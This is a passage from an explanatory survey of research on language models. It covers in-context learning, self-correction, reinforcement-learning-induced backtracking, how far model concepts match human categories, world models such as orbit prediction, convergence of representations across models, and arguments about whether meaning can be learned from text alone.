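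This method can't handle a die unlike any in training. If the known dice show a six 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, no weighted average of them gives a six more than a 50% chance, even after a long run of sixes. A model that estimates the frequencies from the rolls it has seen can go above 50%. Yan and colleagues found that their models also learned to do this when the training data contained many rare tasks alongside three common ones. The representations for new tasks were then almost perpendicular to the task vectors.

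The researchers subtracted each part in turn to test whether the two have different functions. The table shows how much of the improvement from reading the context each subtraction removed, averaged over the middle layers.

| Data | Task vectors removed: common tasks | Task vectors removed: new tasks | Other part removed: common tasks | Other part removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
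| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Sequences where each token depends on the last | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Values above 100% mean that the predictions were worse than without the context. The researchers chose the second part because removing it harmed rare tasks. But removing the same number of random directions had little effect on new tasks, so the separation is not just a result of removing that many directions.

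The causal evidence comes only from these small models. Yan and colleagues saw a similar arrangement in 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as translating a word or giving its opposite, with one exception, but they did not intervene on these models. They also adapted a test from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which gives a Bayesian account of in-context learning in large models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three fictional people. As the number of statements grew from 0 to 128, the weight on the right person rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, but an exact comparison isn't possible because the exact Bayesian probabilities are unknown.

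The account also doesn't cover every task. When the hidden task was a string of nested brackets, no fixed vector summarised it, and the model represented the whole sequence of brackets so far. Some structure in ordinary language may be like this.

### Where the inference departs from Bayes

A Bayesian reader can't learn anything by imagining data. Suppose a coin has shown three heads in four tosses and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the next toss is heads is 2/3. It would rise to 5/7 after an imagined head and fall to 4/7 after an imagined tail, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 2/3. A model whose probability averaged 0.73 after the imagined toss would have changed its prediction without any new evidence.

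Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested it by having models continue simple artificial data and comparing their later predictions with their first ones. The property held over short continuations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The researchers report violations for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian model's would. They warn against uses such as asking a language model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial, because the result could depend on the order in which it generates the patients.

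The requirement applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. Order matters in most text, so a model could reasonably treat a list of tosses as a document with a trend. Even the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to the order of the examples. The drift therefore rules out exact Bayesian inference for this kind of data, but not the looser claim that a model considers possible readings of a text and adjusts their probabilities as evidence arrives.

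### Asking a model to check its answer

The word "pitcher" helps a model interpret "bat", but a request to check an answer usually adds no new evidence about the problem, and early models often did worse after such a request. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

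Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. If a model is right with probability $a$, and revision fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)f - ab.$$

A model that starts at 90% accuracy and spoils 5% of its right answers when it revises them must fix more than 45% of its wrong ones to improve. If revision stops once the answer is correct, no right answers are spoiled, so accuracy can't fall. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% when revision stopped this way.

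*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities. The weaker models it tested corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the strongest one, perhaps because the errors that remain in a strong model are harder to fix. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. A range of open models recovered, sometimes without mentioning the error, even if they had no special training in long reasoning. An inserted error may be easier to detect than a model's own, because the model assigned its own error enough probability to generate it.

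By 2026, the results depended strongly on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that involved making a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Finding a solution is hard, but anyone can check one by substituting the values. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark.

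| Model | Logic puzzles, first answer | Logic puzzles, revised | Multiple choice, first answer | Multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

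On the puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 12.8% of answers and changed 13.3% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right move, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation. That comparison matters because Huang and colleagues found that taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2% accuracy on school mathematics, while nine answers from copies of the model that criticised one another gave 83.0%. The large gains on the puzzles suggest that models can check answers of this kind, but drawing several answers without revising them might have produced some of the same gains.

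### What reinforcement learning changed

In these experiments, researchers asked for the revision, but reasoning models often revise without being asked before they give a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how the team trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a base model. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but placed no conditions on the reasoning. During training, the model's average score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. One intermediate version interrupted its solution of an equation with "wait" and went through the steps again.

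A reward for the final answer can encourage revision because each update affects every token of a response. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. Three of the four that include a revision are correct, but only one of the four without a revision is. GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero, then gives each correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages total +2 for the responses with a revision and −2 for the others, so the update makes revising more likely.

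*SRPO* (2025) likewise found little checking early in reinforcement learning and clear backtracking later. But longer responses are not good evidence of better revision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the algorithm divides each response's update by its length. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 100 tokens, which favours long wrong answers. They also found that R1-Zero wrote more reflections than its base model, but responses with reflections were not necessarily more accurate.

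### Backtracking in base models

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero. It already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", as did nearly all the other base models they tested. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the ability to recover from misleading reasoning appears consistently during pretraining. In one test, the researchers showed a model its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait,", and the model then recognised the mistake.

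In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints to trace where models' use of it comes from. The table shows how many models used it at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens after different kinds of training.

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
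| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training from a base model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning from a model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the 18 reinforcement learning runs in the first row, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.

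The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 began using "wait" regularly during midtraining, when its developers added text containing worked reasoning. Its rate rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after midtraining, and reinforcement learning directly on the base model then raised it to 12.7. In a test with planted errors, this reinforcement learning made the model's revision words a more reliable sign that a step was wrong, but the model also used them more often when nothing was wrong.

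A base model that writes "wait" may therefore have learned to do so from other models' reasoning, so its backtracking doesn't show that the behavior came from ordinary text. The word is also only a sign of revision, and a model can correct a step without announcing it, although Kou and colleagues found that phrases such as "hold on" did not take the word's place. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason by repeatedly updating their representations instead of writing steps. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several updates and then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases, but the questions on which it switched may also have differed in difficulty.

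### Using concepts or building them

Neither updating on context nor revising can add a lasting concept, because the weights stay the same. Both can combine existing features in new ways while the text remains in the context. If a prompt says that a dax is a striped bird that can't fly, a model can answer that a dax is an animal by using the features it already has for birds and animals. It needs no permanent feature for "dax". Similarly, with the new dice, the model represented frequencies it had never seen, but it had already learned in training how to estimate frequencies.

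A model's ability to revise its reasoning could depend on a concept that reinforcement learning created or on one that already existed. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model reflected on its own reasoning in only about 0.6% of responses to mathematics problems, but its representations already distinguished reflective from non-reflective states. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use an existing distinction more often. The dispute over repeated attempts is partly about whether it also lets the model solve new problems.

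### How revisions return to the weights

A revised answer is text, so developers can train on it. Guo and colleagues did this when they built DeepSeek-R1. After a round of reinforcement learning, they generated many responses, kept only the good ones (a method called rejection sampling), and fine-tuned the model on them. They also used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to train smaller models. Kou and colleagues found that one of these, based on Qwen2.5-32B, went from almost never writing "wait" to writing it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, while its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 89.5%. Another model trained on written-out reasoning rarely wrote "wait" but began many sentences with "but" and "perhaps", so how a model phrases its revisions seems to depend on the text it learns from.

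*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes a more deliberate version. The researchers trained a model on examples of wrong steps followed by a special token that signals a return to an earlier step. When the model ran, it used this token to search through possible solutions. They then trained it on the results of the search, which built the temporary revisions into its weights and let it give good answers without searching.

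How well this works depends on which answers are selected. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of problems right at first and 70% after revising. If it were trained on all the revised answers, 30% of its training examples would be wrong. An automatic check can remove those, but if it tests only the final answer, it keeps responses that reached the right result through faulty reasoning, and the next model learns from that reasoning too.

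## How far the learned concepts match human ones

A feature can pass the three tests for a concept and still differ from the human concept it is named after. For example, a feature might respond to mentions of birds in any wording and drive the model's answers, but also respond to bats. Researchers look for such differences by comparing models with records of how people sort things into categories and use those categories.

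### What a match would require

| Requirement | Example of a match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same boundaries | A penguin counts as a bird | A bat counts as a bird |
| The same typical members | A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin | Every bird is equally typical |
| The same inferences | An unfamiliar bird probably lays eggs | Only birds named in the training text lay eggs |
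| Application to new cases | A definition of "rhyme" goes with recognising new rhymes | The definition is right but the judgements are wrong |

According to *LECAT* (2026), people also readily learn exceptions, such as penguins being birds that can't fly, and they use different features of a concept in different situations. For example, we choose a lime in a shop by its colour and shape but recognise lime in a dessert by its sourness.

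### Category boundaries

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of human and model category boundaries. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychological studies from the 1970s, and tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they grouped the items' vectors with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact clusters. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means the groups are identical.

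Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer, though choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the second figure slightly. BERT, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2vec did about as well as recent models, as we would expect if much of the structure comes from word co-occurrence. OLMo-7B reached about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of its 557,000 training steps.

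### Typical members

Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the cosine between an item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings. For input vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The match with people's ratings was even worse in the layers that separated categories best.

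However, a low correlation here doesn't show that a model doesn't represent typicality. The cosine partly reflects how writers use the two words, and someone who mentions a robin rarely needs to add that it is a bird. A model could also compute typicality in its later layers when a question requires it. Prompts with a few examples can reveal structure that single words don't, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* to recover concepts that resemble people's.

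When models name a member of a category, they favour typical members more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models with an established survey of people. Asked to name a tree, 95% of the models answered oak, but only 31% of people gave it first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. Even so, 92% of the models' answers matched an answer from at least one person.

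These percentages probably exaggerate the difference between what models have learned and what people know. A model that always gives its most probable answer would produce "oak" every time, even if the probability of "oak" were only 31%. The 20 categories in the comparison also have stronger favourite answers than the full set of 96. The models clearly contain information about which members are typical, but their answers vary much less than people's.

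Language models seem to be worse at judging how typical an event is than how typical an object is. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models could not judge the typicality of events accurately in most of its experiments. The models therefore also struggled with the inferences people draw when someone bothers to mention an ordinary event.

### Whether models compress more than people

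Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping of $n$ items by

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2}_{\text{distortion}},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$, $e_i$ is an item's vector and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average vector of its group. Complexity is the number of bits that the group reveals about which item it contains. Distortion measures how spread out the groups are. The clusters from every model had lower totals than the human categories, which the researchers interpret as greater statistical efficiency at the expense of meaning.

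This comparison has a problem. Suppose a model places robin, owl, penguin and salmon at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, owl, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin, owl / penguin, salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

K-means chooses the model's clusters to minimize distortion, and the formula measures distortion among the model's own vectors, so these clusters have an advantage before the comparison begins. Their lower totals show that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the model's space, but they are weak evidence about how much humans or the model compress concepts. Lower totals were also not associated with better performance on a test of general knowledge.

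### Inferences about kinds

People accept "lions have manes" although lionesses and cubs have none. Psychologists explain this by a principled connection, meaning that people see the property as part of being that kind of thing. A model that judged such sentences only by how common the property is would get them wrong.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate how characteristic a property is of a kind, using seven types of sentences. Three of the types express principled connections. All twelve models rated the properties in these three types as more characteristic than those in the other four, and for nine models the ranking of the seven types followed people's ratings.

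The match was less consistent for properties like lions' manes, which characterise a kind but belong to only a minority of its members. In a stricter test, seven models still rated these properties as more characteristic, while the other five showed no significant difference. Several models also treated merely striking properties as characteristic, such as attacking swimmers in the case of sharks. The better models therefore make a distinction that they could not draw from frequency alone, but models don't yet make it reliably across the board.

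### Correct definitions and wrong applications

When a person defines a concept correctly, we usually assume they understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether that assumption holds for language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts, then classified examples, wrote new ones and edited existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when its definition was right. If a model defines a kind of rhyme correctly and then misjudges four of ten word pairs, its rate is 40%.

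The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but their potemkin rates (how often they failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly) were high in every domain. We might expect this from next-token training, because a textbook definition recurs in similar words across many documents, whereas a model has to work out a new example.

The study also tried a harder entry test, which required the model to answer classification questions as well as define the concept. It counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would meet that standard only 35% of the time. People can also misapply concepts they define well, so the rates are most informative when compared with human scores on the same questions. The results show that definitions were a poor test of understanding in models from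 2025 and earlier, but they don't show how often 2026 models misapply concepts they can define.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Physics gives researchers an exact standard for the right concept, which language lacks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

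They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They fitted formulas to the model's force predictions and got a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

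In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Their predictions were also mostly poor, and the laws those predictions implied were wrong. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could apply Newton's law when asked could still fail because it didn't recognise the quantity.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated at first. After training, the vectors still formed only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances a model can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

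Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use and used linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from it. The table gives the probes' $R^2$.

| Positions the model sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
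| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, the model needs the force. If $a$ is the planet's acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between positions, the next position is approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a\,\Delta t^2.$$

A model with 100 positions in its context can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. This also gave lower errors, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. The model had learned a concept that suits its task, just as Hinton's network learned people's generations but not their sex.

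Liu and colleagues explain why the first model failed, but they don't fully answer the objection, because they read the force with probes and did not repeat the test of fine-tuning the model on a new task. A model that predicts accurately may still not have learned the concept we have in mind.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit with the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned models on arbitrary labels for board positions, the models were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. The models had been pretrained to predict legal moves, and the differences between such boards matter less for that task. Pretraining still taught the models something useful about the rest of the board, raising a transformer's accuracy at telling which player had more tiles from 75% to 96%.

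### Correct output from fractured parts

Two networks can also give the same answer to every input while organising the underlying concept differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with small networks that take the position of a pixel and return its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the most interesting of 15 variants. The researchers trained a second network with the same layers from random weights until it drew the same skull.

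In the bred network, units in the early layers respond symmetrically to the left and right of the image. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye while the image remains a recognisable skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits what should be one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one property disturbs others. The difference remained when they changed weights in random combinations, so it doesn't depend on looking at individual units.

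The experiment shows that a network can produce perfect output from a poorly organised representation, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The trained network saw every pixel of one image, so it gained nothing by reusing what it learned about the left half for the right. People on Picbreeder kept choosing networks whose variants looked good, which favours weights that can change without ruining the picture. A language model has to predict text it hasn't seen, and reusing one concept across many contexts helps with that.

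Kumar and colleagues' first language-model example is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They acknowledge that such errors become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain inside them. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether it does. To investigate, they can disrupt a fact in one task and test whether the model still uses it in another, as *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) does with OLMo-2-7B.

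Interventions on Claude models suggest that their concepts are only partly fragmented. Features for "opposite" worked across languages, but replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which author the model named without changing the language it wrote in.

### Whether different models converge

If networks with different designs arrive at similar concepts, those concepts are less likely to be accidents of one training run. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* explains that they tested it by measuring whether different models place the same items close together.

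Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, extend the idea to changes of context. They tested about 1,000 words in 23 base models from six families. For each word, they measured displacement, the difference between its representation in a neutral prompt and its representation in a prompt about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge.

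To test whether models share a pattern of displacements, they predicted how a held-out word $w$ would move in one model from the way other words moved there:

$$\hat{\phi}'(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, \phi'(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

Here $\phi'(w_j)$ is the displacement of word $w_j$ in the target model, and $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in another model. If "lime" has a cosine of 0.9 with "lemon" and 0.1 with "sofa" in the other model, its predicted displacement in the target model is 90% of the displacement of "lemon" plus 10% of the displacement of "sofa". These predictions were consistently better than predictions made with shuffled weights, which were close to chance.

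The similarities between words also agreed across models, with most pairs of models scoring above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 at matching depths. Agreement was lower when the researchers scrambled the contexts or compared the models with word2vec, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the agreement. Models that scored higher on a knowledge test had patterns of displacements closer to that of the largest Qwen model ($r = 0.78$). Model size predicted this closeness less well ($r = 0.31$).

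But not all of these models are independent. Mistral made three of them by shrinking a fourth, and all 23 learned from large text collections that probably overlap. Hu and colleagues mostly compare models with one another, so their results show that the models share a structure, which may or may not match the human one. The closest link to people is that words people rate as more concrete moved in more uniform directions.

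Critics also question how researchers measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that deeper and wider networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations don't match more closely. Deeper networks score higher partly because researchers often report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. If each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of a high score by luck, independently of the others, the 12-layer models would get at least one high score 13% of the time and the 48-layer models 90% of the time.

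Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by shuffling the items many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. For example, two networks might both place robins next to sparrows but differ in how far they place birds from fish.

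Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that it can remove overall similarity because of how it handles the maximum over layers, so they consider global convergence an open question. Hu and colleagues also used a shuffling correction and still found aligned displacements, but only among language models.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) stresses that the answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. If any linear map is allowed and there are fewer words than dimensions, one model's vectors can almost always be mapped exactly onto another's, whatever they represent. If every distance must be equal, models of different widths will almost never match. There is good evidence that models share neighbourhoods, but it is not enough to show that they converge on a single representation of the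 world.

### The argument that text alone cannot give meaning

Even a perfect match in structure would not satisfy everyone. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. Text used for training contains only form.
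3. A learner that has access only to form cannot learn its relation to something else.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In its thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never seen the objects they write about, so it can't help when the other person urgently needs advice about an unfamiliar situation.

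One answer rejects the first premise, at least for some concepts, by holding that much of a word's meaning is its role in inference. On this view, understanding "grandmother" is largely knowing that a grandmother is a parent's mother, and text can teach such relations. The view is less convincing for "sour", because someone who knew every sentence about sourness but had never tasted anything would seem to lack part of the concept.

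Another answer accepts that meaning involves the world but holds that text gives some access to it. Writers describe what they observe, so the patterns in their text carry information about things as well as words. But those patterns may fit more than one interpretation. If people used "left" and "right" symmetrically, swapping the two words throughout a library would leave every pattern intact, and no learner could tell from the text which word meant which side. Real usage isn't symmetrical, since writers mention that most people write with their right hand, but this helps only if the learner can already connect enough other words to the world.

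A third answer is that a model's words might refer to things through the people who wrote its training text. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm" because others in their community can identify the trees. Critics can reply that a person intends to use the word as others do, and whether a model has any such intention is part of the dispute.

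The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Many current models learn from images too, and post-training adds human preferences and the results of running code. Software tests, for example, give the model information about what a program does, beyond the program's text. The argument's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for these models, but this doesn't establish how much meaning they have learned.

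*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between models doesn't settle what their representations are about, because similar networks may share a spurious correlation. Suppose a feature in every network responds to birds and also to bats at dusk. It could stand for "bird" and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly stand for "bird or bat at dusk". Agreement among the networks is consistent with both readings. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task. If a model treats a bat as a bird and then corrects itself when told that the animal suckles its young, we have some reason to call the first response a mistake about birds.
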